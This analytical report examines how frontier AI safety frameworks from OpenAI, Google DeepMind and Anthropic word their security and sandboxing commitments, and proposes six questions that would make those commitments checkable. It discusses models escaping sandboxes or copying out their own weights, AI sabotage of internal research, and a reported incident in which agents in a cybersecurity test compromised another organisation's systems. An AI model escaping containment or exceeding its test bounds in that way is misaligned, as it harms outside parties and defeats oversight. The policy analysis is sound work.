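# Turning vague security language in frontier AI safety commitments into checkable requirements

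## What makes a security promise checkable

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Many of them publish a frontier safety framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and the safeguards it will apply. For security, they promise to protect their models from theft and to test them in places where a misbehaving model cannot do damage elsewhere. They tend to describe both promises in general terms, especially "secure", "sandboxed" and "isolated". None of these words has one agreed meaning, so an outsider often cannot tell whether a company has kept its promises. The problem became pressing in 2026, after several incidents during the testing of new models.

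A requirement is checkable if two competent assessors with the same evidence would reach the same verdict on it. A familiar kind of claim, "the evaluation was run in a secure, isolated environment", fails this test because two honest engineers could inspect the same machines and disagree on whether it is true. The claim doesn't specify whether the environment protected the model or protected everything else from the model. "Isolated" may mean cut off from the public internet, from the company's office network, or only from other jobs on the same machine. The claim also leaves open whether the model could download software during the test, which would require some connection, whether an engineer tried to break out beforehand, and whether anyone outside the company would have heard if the isolation had failed.

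### The parts of a test environment

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers called the model weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), a chapter on how to regulate frontier AI, describes the worry that a thief could then remove the model's protections and use its capabilities at a fraction of the training cost.

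Tests of AI agents (models that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer) usually involve two sets of machines. One set stores the model's weights and has specialised chips that compute what the model does next. The other runs the commands, typically inside a container or a virtual machine. A container packages a program with the files it needs and isolates it from other programs on the same computer, but all the containers on that computer share its kernel, the core of the operating system. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer in software and has its own kernel, so a program inside it usually has to get through one more layer to escape.

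Either can serve as a sandbox, a restricted environment in which a program runs so that it cannot affect systems outside, but sandboxes can vary in how restricted they are. The security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives more than one definition of the term. Under the first, which comes from a 2000 bulletin, a sandbox gives an untrusted program only the permissions it needs, which "usually" means no access to stored files or a network. A test environment with a live internet connection could fit that definition. It would also be hard to hold a company to the glossary, because a notice tells readers not to treat its definitions as "official" or "preferred", apart from some that come directly from laws and similar texts. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, found that people also use the word for simulators, networks on which security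 teams practise attacks, model-testing software, and pilot schemes under a regulator's supervision, which need not involve a technical barrier.

Outbound traffic means connections that start inside an environment and leave it, such as a request to download a file. A firewall that blocks only incoming connections does not stop them. An allowlist names the permitted destinations or actions, and everything else is blocked. An air gap is stricter than an allowlist. TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)* definition describes an air-gapped computer as physically separate and unable to connect to other computers by wire or wirelessly, so people have to carry data to it on something like a USB drive.

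### Isolated from what, and against whom

A claim that a computer is "air-gapped" is incomplete unless it specifies which other computer it is air-gapped from. In October 2022, members of the CA/Browser Forum, where browser makers and certificate issuers agree on rules for the web's security certificates, were trying to define the term. *Definition of "Air Gapped"* (Josefowitz, 2022) replies to drafts of that definition. One draft describes the absence of any connection, electrical, wireless or other, that would let a system communicate with another system. Another takes an older definition, about two systems with no physical connection between them, and adds the words "or wirelessly". Without those words, a machine with a working wifi card could arguably have counted as air-gapped. Both drafts define an air gap as a separation between two systems.

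"Isolated" behaves like "distant" or "downhill" in this respect. It describes a relation between an environment and named other systems, and the relation holds against somebody in particular. A container with no network connection is isolated from the internet as far as an ordinary program is concerned. Against a program that can exploit a flaw in the shared kernel, it may not be isolated from anything on the machine. To complete the claim, a company needs a threat model: a statement of which attackers, with which resources and access, the defence is meant to stop. (RAND, a US research organisation, has built a five-step scale of security levels on that idea.)

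Singh and colleagues, who write mostly about robots and industrial systems, reach a similar view from engineering. They argue that containers and virtual machines can help to build a boundary, but that what can be claimed about it still depends on where the software came from, how the host computer is configured, how passwords and keys are handled and how the network is divided. They propose that any claim based on a sandbox follow a fixed form, stating the assumptions, interventions and measurements behind it, the property the system has, the scenarios in which it holds and the uncertainty. Such a claim supports a conclusion about the outside world but does not prove it. The overall claim can be no stronger than its weakest relevant part, so excellent logging does not make up for a boundary that leaks. They say a result misleads when an assumption is left unstated and the reader supplies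 the most favourable one, which is easy to do when a system is described only as "isolated".

### Keeping attackers out and keeping the model in

The same security vocabulary covers two aims. One is to protect the model from attackers, who may want to steal the weights or tamper with them. The other is to protect outside systems from the model, which may do harm while pursuing a task, whether or not anybody intended it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, separates the two. It puts model theft under information security and treats unintended behaviour by an AI system as its own risk category.

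Someone could truthfully call a test set-up "secure" if it contains the model but leaves the weights easy to steal, or if it protects the weights but doesn't contain the model. Suppose a researcher copies a small model's weights onto a laptop, removes the laptop's network hardware and runs a test in an unlocked meeting room. The model can't reach anything beyond the laptop, but anyone passing could take the laptop and the weights with it. Now suppose the test runs in a guarded data centre, where the weights are encrypted and two people must approve any copy, but the model can browse the web for documentation. The weights are hard to steal, but the model can reach any server on the internet that will respond to it.

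A control is a specific safeguard that an assessor can examine separately from the goal it serves. Some controls help both to prevent the theft of model weights and to contain a misbehaving model, which makes the two aims easy to confuse. A limit on outbound traffic, for example, hampers a thief, who has to get an enormous file out, and also restricts a misbehaving model. But each aim calls for a different limit. A cap on the volume of outbound data might stop the weights from getting out and still let through the few kilobytes that a model would need to break into someone's web server.

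### Rules, standards and where to place a requirement

The long-running legal debate over loose and tight wording usually starts from *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), an economic analysis that distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is set. A rule's content is set before people act, while a standard's is set afterwards, when a court or other adjudicator applies it to what they did. In an example from Schuett and colleagues, a motorway speed limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule, whereas a duty to drive at a reasonable speed (which they call a principle) leaves the driver to work out what is required.

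Kaplow treats the choice between rules and standards as largely a question of who has to do which work. Rules typically take more work to write, while standards take more work to use, both for the person deciding how to act and for the adjudicator looking back. People are also more likely to comply with a rule when they can easily find out what it requires. Since drafting happens once and interpretation happens every time, a rule should be worth the work of writing it where the same situation keeps coming up. Only a handful of companies are at the frontier of AI at any moment, which favours a standard, but each of them runs tests repeatedly, which favours a rule.

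Kaplow also separates when a requirement's content is decided from how detailed it is. A rule can be simple or complex, and so can the reasoning an adjudicator applies under a standard. Adding detail to a security policy therefore doesn't necessarily settle its meaning in advance, and a long policy can still leave its decisive term to be interpreted later.

This analysis assumes that someone has the authority to rule on what a vague term means, which a voluntary corporate promise lacks. A court gives "reasonable speed" a meaning when it convicts someone for driving at 60 in fog. If nobody can rule on what counts as a "secure environment", the phrase stays undefined, or the company decides what it meant after the event.

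A separate choice is what the requirement applies to. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, point out that a regulator can intervene when an organisation plans, when it acts, or when its activity has produced results. For a test environment, the options might look like this:

| Requirement on | Example | Main difficulty in checking it |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | No model under test reaches a system outside the test cluster | A clean record may only mean that nobody noticed |
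| Control | The firewall blocks all outbound traffic except to two named addresses | Easy to inspect, but the model may have another route |
| Process | Before each test, staff list possible escape routes, write a plan and record that they followed it | Easy to document, hard to judge for quality |

Coglianese and Lazer think process requirements, which they call management-based regulation, can work well where firms differ a lot and results are hard to monitor. Both conditions seem to hold for AI security. They concede that people disagree about what good management is.

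Their food safety case shows how such a regime can still yield something checkable. US meat inspectors had long relied on looking at carcasses and smelling them, which is a poor way to find microbes, just as visual inspection is a poor way to find an intrusion into a computer network. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture required meat and poultry plants to identify the points in production where they could control a hazard, set their own limit for each point, monitor it and keep records. Inspectors can read the plan and the records and take their own samples, and a plant breaks the law if its plan falls short of the requirements or if it ships contaminated food. The government's wording is flexible, but each plant has to commit to numerical limits, and anyone with its records can check whether it kept to them.

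### Why anyone would want loose wording

Vague language is not always evasive. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, make a strong general case that AI is too varied and changes too fast for fixed, prescriptive rules. To write such a rule, a regulator has to know in advance what the right conduct is, but regulators usually know less than developers do. For example, if a rule bans using race as a variable, a model can still learn to discriminate from postcodes, and the ban may even hinder developers trying to detect the problem. Coglianese and Crum prefer a "leash", a legal duty on firms to manage their risks and maintain human oversight by means the firms choose. The same worry applies to any security rule that names a technology. Schuett and colleagues note that experts are still unsure which AI-specific attacks are feasible and which defences against them work.

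But Coglianese and Crum make an exception for AI tools with a narrow, well-defined job, where a fixed test can be reasonable. For example, they would expect AI-assisted brakes to pass the same test as any other brakes. Checking whether a test machine can open a connection to an outside address seems much more like testing brakes than like testing the open-ended behaviour of a chatbot.

Another argument against precise requirements is that published detail helps attackers, but this only justifies keeping a requirement confidential, not going without one. A company that publishes its firewall settings and allowlist does make an attack easier to plan. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details relevant to security are legitimately confidential, and that outsiders would need expertise to interpret them. Their solution, which seems right, is to give independent auditors deep access under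 tight conditions and have them publish conclusions that others can rely on.

The complaint about box-ticking is harder to answer. A company that has satisfied every item on a list may stop looking for routes the list left out, and more mechanical items make this more tempting. Schuett and colleagues count this among the main drawbacks of specific rules, and Brundage and colleagues worry that audits could also become a checkbox exercise. Better drafting does not remove the danger, but pairing fixed items with an unscripted test, such as paying skilled people to try to break out, may reduce it.

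Schuett and colleagues assess nine safety practices and place security controls near the middle of the range between principles and rules. Security depends heavily on details of implementation, which counts against general rules, but experts have already drafted fairly prescriptive guidance, probably because national security specialists know so much about the subject. For frontier AI as a whole, Schuett and colleagues would begin mostly with principles and move towards rules over time. Their advice assumes, among other things, that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules, and they grant that someone who rejects their assumptions might want more rules from the outset. The advice also requires regulators and third parties to closely oversee how developers comply, so it doesn't support a company that adopts loose wording without that oversight.

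### Six questions

Loose wording is therefore defensible if somebody later specifies what it requires. The questions below help check whether anybody has done so. They are this report's own working tool and do not come from any law or standard.

1. **What is protected?** The weights, users' data and outside systems each need different controls.
2. **Against whom?** The answer is the threat model. It may include criminals, foreign states, the company's own staff and the model itself.
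3. **Where does the boundary run?** This fixes the scope, the set of systems, people and uses to which the promise applies. Shared services matter most here. If a sandbox can fetch software from a company server, and that server fetches it from the internet, the sandbox has a path to the internet.
4. **Which exceptions are allowed?** Allowlists, maintenance access and emergency overrides all belong here, along with the names of those who can add to them.
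5. **What test shows compliance?** Reading a configuration file is one kind of test and trying to break out is another. The date counts too, since Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks.
6. **Who checks, and with what consequence?** The checker may be the company, an auditor it pays, a customer or a regulator, and a failure may cost it a contract, a fine or nothing.

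A promise can cover all six questions and still be weak. For example, "A four-digit code protects the weights" is easy to check, but the code would stop hardly any attackers.

With invented details, the sentence about the secure, isolated environment might become: "From 3 to 14 March, programs that the model ran could not connect to any machine outside the test cluster except one server, which held fixed copies of software and had no internet access. Before the test, an outside firm with the same permissions as the model spent five days looking for another route out, including through known software flaws, and found none. If anyone finds one later, the company will stop testing and tell the regulator within 72 hours." This is longer and less reassuring than the original, but two assessors with the firewall logs and the firm's report could agree on whether it was true. It also covers much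 less than "secure" seemed to, because it contains no promise about theft of the weights.

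## What the commitments and company frameworks say about security

Frontier AI companies first made joint security promises in July 2023, when seven of them, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, gave the White House voluntary commitments. They promised to protect unreleased model weights by investing in cybersecurity and in safeguards against insider threats (staff or contractors who abuse their access). They also promised to give access to the weights only to people whose jobs required it, and to keep them in an "appropriately secure environment".

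An assessor could check the promise about access by comparing a list of account holders with their job descriptions. The promise about the environment is much harder to check, because the companies did not agree on what would make an environment appropriate. That promise was clearly meant to reduce the risk of weights getting out without permission, and it did not deal with what a model might do to other people's computers.

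A UK government paper on emerging safety practices described a stricter approach, in which a company would set risk thresholds in advance, commit to specific mitigations at each one, and be prepared to pause if those mitigations were not in place. Sixteen companies accepted a similar structure in May 2024, when they made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit and agreed to publish safety frameworks. They repeated the 2023 promise to invest in security and gave "robust security controls for unreleased model weights" as an example of a mitigation. Each company had to decide for itself what "robust" meant. When OpenAI (2025) reported on its progress before the next summit, in Paris, it began its account of managing frontier risk with its own framework. Any definite content in the early promises should therefore be in the frameworks.

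*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the twelve published policies. Eleven cover the security of model weights; the exception is the policy of the South Korean company Naver. METR sorts the policies' contents into nine common elements. One is about how hard a company tries to bring out a model's full abilities in evaluations, and another is about when it runs them. None of the nine is about keeping the model contained during the tests.

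### Which attacker, and which controls

Google DeepMind comes closest to naming an attacker. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) defines "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further protection, and recommends a security level for each. The security levels follow RAND's scale, plus a "Security Level 2+" that supplements RAND's second level with measures against insiders and well-resourced outside attackers who do not work for a state.

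| If the model can... | Recommended level |
|---|---|
| Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, with cyberattacks or with large-scale manipulation, to the point of severe harm | 2+ |
| Substantially accelerate AI progress compared with historical rates | 3 |
| Fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | 4 |

Google DeepMind also gives its reasons. For biological and similar weapons, it argues that the people who would gain most from such a model have low to medium resources and probably could not steal it. This argument doesn't address a more capable thief who publishes the stolen weights, although the same passage warns that a leak could be highly damaging. For cyberattacks, it accepts that well-resourced states might want the model but stays at 2+, arguing that automated defences and social adaptation would limit the damage and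 that higher security would slow innovation. Readers may disagree with this trade-off, but they can tell from the explanation that 2+ is not meant to stop a determined state.

The level doesn't specify the controls, though. Google DeepMind says in a footnote that it follows RAND's security goals and principles, not the concrete measures listed beside them, and notes that RAND did not intend those measures as a compliance regime. Its own extra measures for 2+ "may include" controls ranging from background checks to a round-the-clock incident team. Two assessors could therefore agree on which attackers 2+ should stop but disagree on whether Google had reached it.

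OpenAI does roughly the reverse, listing controls and saying little about the strength of the attacker. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds. A "High" capability significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, by which the company means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A "Critical" capability could open a new kind of route. For High models OpenAI requires a list of security practices, and several of them are checkable, or nearly so:

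- staff must log in with more than one proof of identity, from devices the company manages;
- the company must log and review access;
- staff must be on call at all hours to respond to incidents;
- outside auditors must regularly validate the controls, and OpenAI must periodically publish a summary of findings.

Other items are looser. Changes to critical infrastructure "should" get approval from more than one person, and access to models "may" need additional approvals. The framework describes adversaries as "external and internal", which covers everyone from a contractor to a foreign intelligence service. OpenAI also requires itself to maintain detailed threat models, which are presumably more specific, but a reader of the framework can't tell which attackers the listed controls should withstand.

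The list seems to be binding, though there is some doubt because it appears in an appendix of "illustrative" safeguards that OpenAI warns readers not to treat as definitive. But the security part of the appendix opens with "We will require the following practices", and the main text refers to it as the High standard.

### Where the word "sandbox" appears

Both companies mention sandboxes, but for different purposes. Under Level 2+, Google DeepMind gives the example of a sandbox for processing untrusted inputs. This protects the company's systems, and so the weights, from malicious material from outside.

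In the *Preparedness Framework*, sandboxing comes up as a defence against a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues ends its developers did not intend. OpenAI sets out five claims that could show such a model will not cause severe harm:

1. It can't carry out the harmful task on its own.
2. It reliably applies human values.
3. It reliably follows instructions that rule the harm out.
4. Human and AI overseers would catch it in time.
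5. Its surroundings leave it no way to act.

Limits on internet access, credentials and files support the fifth claim, and OpenAI suggests a good test for them. In a "canary evaluation", testers see whether the model can get past simpler, weaker versions of the real barriers. If it can't, it probably can't get past the real ones either. Success gives the company an early warning.

But OpenAI needs only "one or more" of the five claims, as long as they cover every plausible known route to severe harm. It could argue that a model's values are sound and build no sandbox. It could also build a sandbox but skip the canary evaluation, since both are examples of measures it might take.

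The third sandbox is in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written in May 2026 to meet new laws in California and the European Union. Its list of security measures includes this sentence: "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress [outbound traffic] by default." This is the most direct statement about containment in the three documents. It describes current practice, so it is either true or false. But it leaves out what the sandbox separates the model from, which traffic is restricted, and who may change the default. It also appears under "insider threats", next to staff screening, which suggests that the aim is to stop employees from smuggling something out. The same restriction might hold back a misbehaving model, but the document doesn't say that it should.

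Less than three months later, OpenAI raised its requirements after AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had compromised another organisation's systems. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced "stronger isolation" for any job that runs code written by a model, and network controls designed so that one compromised job or service does not by itself open a way to the internet or to other internal networks. A tester could check the network controls by taking over one job and seeing what can be reached from it. Outsiders cannot tell whether the incident made the sentence from May false. A sandbox with restricted outbound traffic may well have existed but had a flaw, in which case the sentence would still have been true.

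### Internal use and testing

The companies' clauses on internal use are narrow. Google DeepMind divides its protections into security mitigations, which guard the weights against theft and tampering, and deployment mitigations, such as monitoring and safety training. For misuse risks, it requires deployment mitigations only before external deployment. For the risks of automated AI research, it also requires them for "high-risk internal deployment", but expressly exempts further development of the model.

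Security mitigations apply during development, and Google DeepMind notes that they also protect against a model "exfiltrating itself", or copying its own weights out. But a control that prevents this does not necessarily stop a model from attacking someone else's server.

OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment for a model with High cyber capability before "large-scale internal deployment". A capability test that a researcher runs for an afternoon probably doesn't count as large-scale deployment. OpenAI warns that a model able to bypass sandboxing or monitoring could undermine the company's ability to track every other risk, but it attaches that warning to the capability threshold and not to the environment where staff test whether a model has crossed it. The *Frontier Governance Framework* has a similar gap, because its risk processes cover models that OpenAI has deployed externally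 and, "in some cases", internally.

A company tests a model to learn whether it is dangerous, so it has to choose the test environment before it knows. A safeguard that begins only after the model is found to have reached a threshold will not be in place during the test that first shows this.

### When the company misses its own standard

How strict a standard is also depends on what happens when a company does not meet it. Google DeepMind will accept the remaining risk of a model at a Critical Capability Level if, among other conditions, the weights have the recommended security level "or we otherwise assess that the level of security applied is adequate". It can make that assessment because the security matches or exceeds what other developers apply to similar models, or because the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. The first ground is circular if every company uses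 it, because two companies with weak security could each justify it by citing the other's.

OpenAI has a comparable clause with tighter conditions. If another developer releases a similarly dangerous system, OpenAI may lower its own safeguards, but only if it judges that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly admits that it is doing so, and stays more protective than the other developer. An outsider can look for at least the public admission.

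OpenAI had no security standard for Critical models when it published the framework. It wrote that it would "halt further development" until it had specified one, and that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique, noted that the company had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities.

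The clause became relevant on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI concluded that a new model, Astra, might have Critical cyber capability. Around that time, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, until 28 August. Smaller-scale training and evaluation continued under stricter controls. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, confirmed the Critical rating and stated that the company's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm for release. OpenAI made both judgements under its existing framework. Four weeks later, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices".

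It is unclear whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt. A critic could say that OpenAI continued developing a possibly Critical model, at a smaller scale, before anyone had seen a Critical standard. OpenAI could answer that the rating became definite only in September, that it had specified stronger controls by then, and that it never promised to publish them before going on. Both readings fit the text. OpenAI did pause, which by its own account caused great cost and delay, so it did not simply ignore its policy. But a standard can be "specified" without anyone outside the company seeing it, so outsiders cannot tell which reading is right.

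### The six questions put to three documents

| | OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, High models | OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is protected? | Models, data and company systems; outside systems through separate misalignment safeguards | Weights, training data and customer data | The weights, against theft and tampering |
| Against whom? | "External and internal" adversaries, strength not given | Unauthorised access, including by insiders | At 2+, insiders and well-resourced non-state groups; above that, RAND's goals |
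| Where is the boundary? | "Workload isolation", from what not given | Around "model execution", from what not given | No boundary given for test environments |
| Which exceptions? | Lower safeguards if a rival releases a similar system, on stated conditions | Implied by "by default", not listed | Any security the company judges "adequate" |
| What test? | Penetration tests and red-teaming, no pass mark | The same, plus two outside security audits | Penetration tests, no pass mark |
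| Who checks? | Outside auditors; company leaders decide, a board committee may review their decisions and the full board may reverse them | Outside auditors; two legal regimes | Internal governance bodies |

(Penetration testing and red-teaming both mean paying skilled people to attack the system.)

The audits in the second column are ISO 27001 certification and a SOC 2 Type II report. ISO 27001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages information security. In a SOC 2 Type II report, an auditor gives an opinion on whether the controls a company has described worked over a period of months. Both provide a useful outside check, but they depend on which systems the company submits, and OpenAI doesn't say whether its research clusters are included. An auditor could also find that all the described controls worked without testing whether a sandbox can be escaped.

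The passages METR quotes from other large developers show a similar mix of firm and loose wording. Meta commits to stop developing a model that reaches its critical risk threshold if it cannot mitigate the risk. Amazon will apply "appropriate safeguards" when a model crosses a threshold. xAI outlines thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". Microsoft uses qualitative thresholds and defends them as offering "important flexibility" while the science is young. These passages are about safeguards in general, though all four policies also cover the security of weights. They differ in what a company must do once it finds a danger, and only Meta's names a definite consequence.

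### Scoring twelve frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a research organisation, tried to measure how much these documents commit companies to. They adapted their criteria from an earlier paper that applies risk management in aviation, nuclear power and banking to AI. The 65 weighted criteria fall into four groups: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance. The researchers scored twelve companies on every criterion. For each of the 780 scores, they published the supporting quotation, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so readers can check it.

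The totals ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a hypothetical company that copied the best existing practice on each criterion would score 51%, almost three times the median. So about half of what they ask for already exists in some company's policy, but no single company has all of it.

Security falls within the group on treating risks, under "containment measures". Here that term covers measures against both theft of a model and a model copying itself out. The group as a whole had a median score of 21% and a best-practice score of 54%. Those figures also include continuous monitoring and safeguards against misuse, so they are only a rough guide to security.

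Under the scoring scheme used by Stelling and colleagues, each framework should contain pairs of measurable thresholds. If a model's capability reaches one threshold, the company's protection must reach the other, and if it can't, work must pause. The company should also explain why that much protection keeps the risk below a maximum it has stated. Google DeepMind pairs capability levels with security levels, but because it adopts RAND's goals without RAND's measures, its security levels have no measurable threshold.

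Their main finding is that vague commitments make it hard to predict what a company will do, assess whether its planned response is adequate, or determine whether it has kept its word. They cite phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" in commitments about major decisions such as pausing, as well as promises to develop mitigations later. They also warn that measuring risk against competitors could lower standards across the industry. Oversight was also weak, with seven of the twelve companies scoring zero on involving internal auditors.

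Stelling and colleagues scored companies' documents rather than their conduct, and checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, so a company with excellent security and a short policy would score badly. They also acknowledge that the scoring involves judgement and that low scores may be natural in such a young field. A score of 18% therefore doesn't measure how safe a company is, or mean that its policy is a failure. The gap between 18% and 51% is more informative, because it shows that companies could already write firmer commitments.

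### Frameworks that are meant to change

The companies offer a general defence in their own documents, which were not written in reply to this study. OpenAI calls its framework a "living document" that it expects to keep updating as it learns more. Google DeepMind says its own is based on "early and evolving research" and expects it to change substantially. It also says it can't always anticipate which protections will suit models beyond the current frontier, so it may choose them only when a model reaches a threshold. Both companies may also do more than they have written down. Google DeepMind states that its security may commonly exceed the levels it recommends, and Google DeepMind (2025) had already described applying mitigations before models reach those thresholds.

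Much of this is reasonable, since a detailed rule from 2023 about how to contain a chatbot would be of little use for agents that can find unknown flaws in a browser. OpenAI was able to tighten its isolation rules within weeks of the incident, and by November its *Managing frontier AI risk* presented sandboxed environments as the company's way of containing models during research.

But the defence justifies changing requirements, not leaving them undefined. A company can publish an exact rule, find that it was wrong, and publish a different one that readers can compare with the first. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification, and they argue that without change logs and reasons, an outsider can't easily tell whether a company is adapting its commitments or backing away from them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* includes a change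 log, and in the *Frontier Governance Framework* the company promises to publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days. These measures help only where the original text had a definite meaning. The log would record the change if OpenAI removed "by default" from its sentence about sandboxes, but not if it doubled the number of exceptions to the default, because the sentence would stay the same.

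## Anthropic's security standard and its changing threat model

Anthropic keeps a change log for its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and leaves old versions online, so readers can trace how the company has rewritten a commitment. The AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Security Standard, which is meant to prevent theft of model weights, is a good example. It defines the potential thieves more precisely than OpenAI's framework does, but in late 2025 people at Anthropic and an outside critic still disagreed over whether it covered the staff of the cloud companies that run the models.

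### What the standard required

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) took effect on 14 May 2025. It required the ASL-3 standard for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or that could fully automate the job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. For such a model, the company had to be "highly protected" against most attempts to steal the weights, and the policy listed the attackers this covered.

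| The standard had to stop | It did not have to stop |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal hackers and organised cybercrime groups | State programmes that target Anthropic specifically |
| Terrorist organisations | About ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can build new attacks from "zero-days", flaws the software's maker doesn't know about |
| Corporate espionage teams | Some insiders, described in a footnote |
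| "Internal employees", apart from those in the footnote | |
| State programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques | |

Anthropic left out the strongest outside groups because it expected further testing to confirm that the model would add little to the harm they could already do.

The standard was much looser about controls. Anthropic had to map the threats, align with industry security frameworks, develop plans for audits, and document how models would meet these criteria in a partner's data centre. Under each heading, Anthropic listed measures it "expected" to use, such as encryption, access management and log management. The only number that looked firm was that 5–10% of employees would probably need to work on security or something close to it. Anthropic had put its own share at about 8% in May 2024, so meeting that figure required nothing new.

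Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decided whether the company met the standard. They had to share their decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on its policy. About once a year, a third party would review whether the company had followed the policy's procedures, but not "substantive outcomes". The reviewer could therefore confirm that the right people had signed a report on the security without judging whether the security was adequate.

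Anthropic chose this looseness in October 2024, when it replaced specific safeguards in the policy with overall standards so that it could adapt as it learned more. Its policy web page still shows a list, from the day of that change, of the controls it planned to use (Anthropic, 2026). Staff would get only temporary access to weights, and only with a hardware key, a stated reason and a colleague's approval. Fake weights would serve as bait for intruders. An assessor could check most of these items, but Anthropic labelled the list "non-binding", and the binding text had no such detail.

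On the same page, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late. It could identify the delay because the first version of the policy set a specific interval, requiring evaluations every three months. Anthropic then lengthened the interval to six months, which it said would avoid rushed, lower-quality tests.

### Activation in May 2025

Anthropic activated ASL-3 on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It called this a precaution because it had not yet determined whether the model had reached the weapons threshold. In its report on the activation, Anthropic wrote that it aimed to make the model harder to misuse for catastrophic harm and to protect the weights from theft.

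The security controls Anthropic disclosed at the time included two-person approval for access to weights and limits on outbound bandwidth. Two-person approval means that one dishonest employee, or a hacker using one employee's account, cannot copy the weights without a second person's approval. The bandwidth limit slows theft because the weights are a large file. To use invented figures, a thief could copy out two terabytes of weights in about half an hour at one gigabyte per second, but would need more than two days at ten megabytes per second, which gives the security team a chance to notice. Whether a real limit is strict enough depends on the size of the file, the cap, and how quickly someone would respond to an alarm, so an outsider who knows only that a limit exists can't judge it.

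### The insider footnote

Eight days before the activation, Anthropic had changed the footnote on insiders. The left-hand column shows the wording Anthropic had used in version 2.1.

| | Version 2.1 (31 March 2025) | Version 2.2 (14 May 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | "robust insider risk controls to mitigate most insider risk" | "robust controls to mitigate basic insider risk" |
| Out of scope | "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" |
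| Who is "sophisticated"? | Not defined | Anyone inside who has lasting access, or "can request time-limited access", to "systems that process model weights" |

The only insiders the old wording expressly excluded were highly skilled ones working for a state. An engineer who could log in to the relevant machines and wanted to sell the weights was presumably part of the "most insider risk" that Anthropic had to mitigate. The new wording put that engineer out of scope. It still required Anthropic to stop insiders with no access to the systems that process weights, who are least able to steal them.

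"Sophisticated" also now has an odd meaning, because it depends on access rather than skill. A highly skilled hacker in the finance department counts as only a basic risk if they lack access. Anthropic didn't publish how many people had access or could request it, so outsiders could not tell whether the exclusion covered a handful of employees or most of the technical staff.

Anthropic called this a "minor revision" and gave its reasons in the change log. For weapons, it was worried about large numbers of people getting an unguarded model, and it thought a universal jailbreak (a trick that reliably defeats a model's safeguards) was more likely than theft to cause this. It added that few employees would be capable of theft. For automated research, it was worried mainly about AI systems sabotaging work inside the company, which doesn't require theft.

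The argument about weapons is weaker than it looks, because the number of employees who could steal the weights affects how likely a theft is, but not how bad it would be. A single employee who published the weights would give everyone an unguarded model, which is the outcome Anthropic feared. Another problem, raised by a commenter in the later LessWrong discussion, is that criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account. If the exclusion covers many technical staff, it is hard to see how a company could be highly protected against organised crime without also defending against what those accounts can do.

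Anthropic made the change public and explained it, as its own rules required. The following week it announced two-person approval, which also works against the insiders it had just excluded. Its defences may not have weakened, but it had stopped promising that they would hold against those insiders.

### Do cloud staff count as insiders?

Anthropic doesn't run its models only on its own premises. Customers can use Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose data centres need working copies of the weights. In November 2025, Habryka, in *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, argued that this arrangement broke the commitment. Habryka runs LessWrong, the online forum where the post appeared. The argument has four steps:

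1. The standard promises protection against corporate espionage teams, with no exception for teams at Amazon, Google or Microsoft.
2. If a senior executive at one of those companies backed such a team, it would have almost unlimited physical access to machines that hold the weights.
3. A competent team with that access could extract the weights without much difficulty.
4. So Anthropic is not highly protected against a group it named.

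Habryka objected that Anthropic's practice did not match the text of its policy. He thought such a theft was unlikely, with about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk in the next year. He also did not call Anthropic's choice especially reckless.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its deployment environments, including the clouds, without exception. This reply covered where the protections applied, but Habryka had asked about people. According to Habryka, Clinton later added that the May revision addressed the concern by excluding sophisticated insiders. Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, at first wrote that the revision put this threat out of scope too. On that view, cloud staff with access to the machines are insiders, as they would be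 under the definition Karnofsky had found on the website of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

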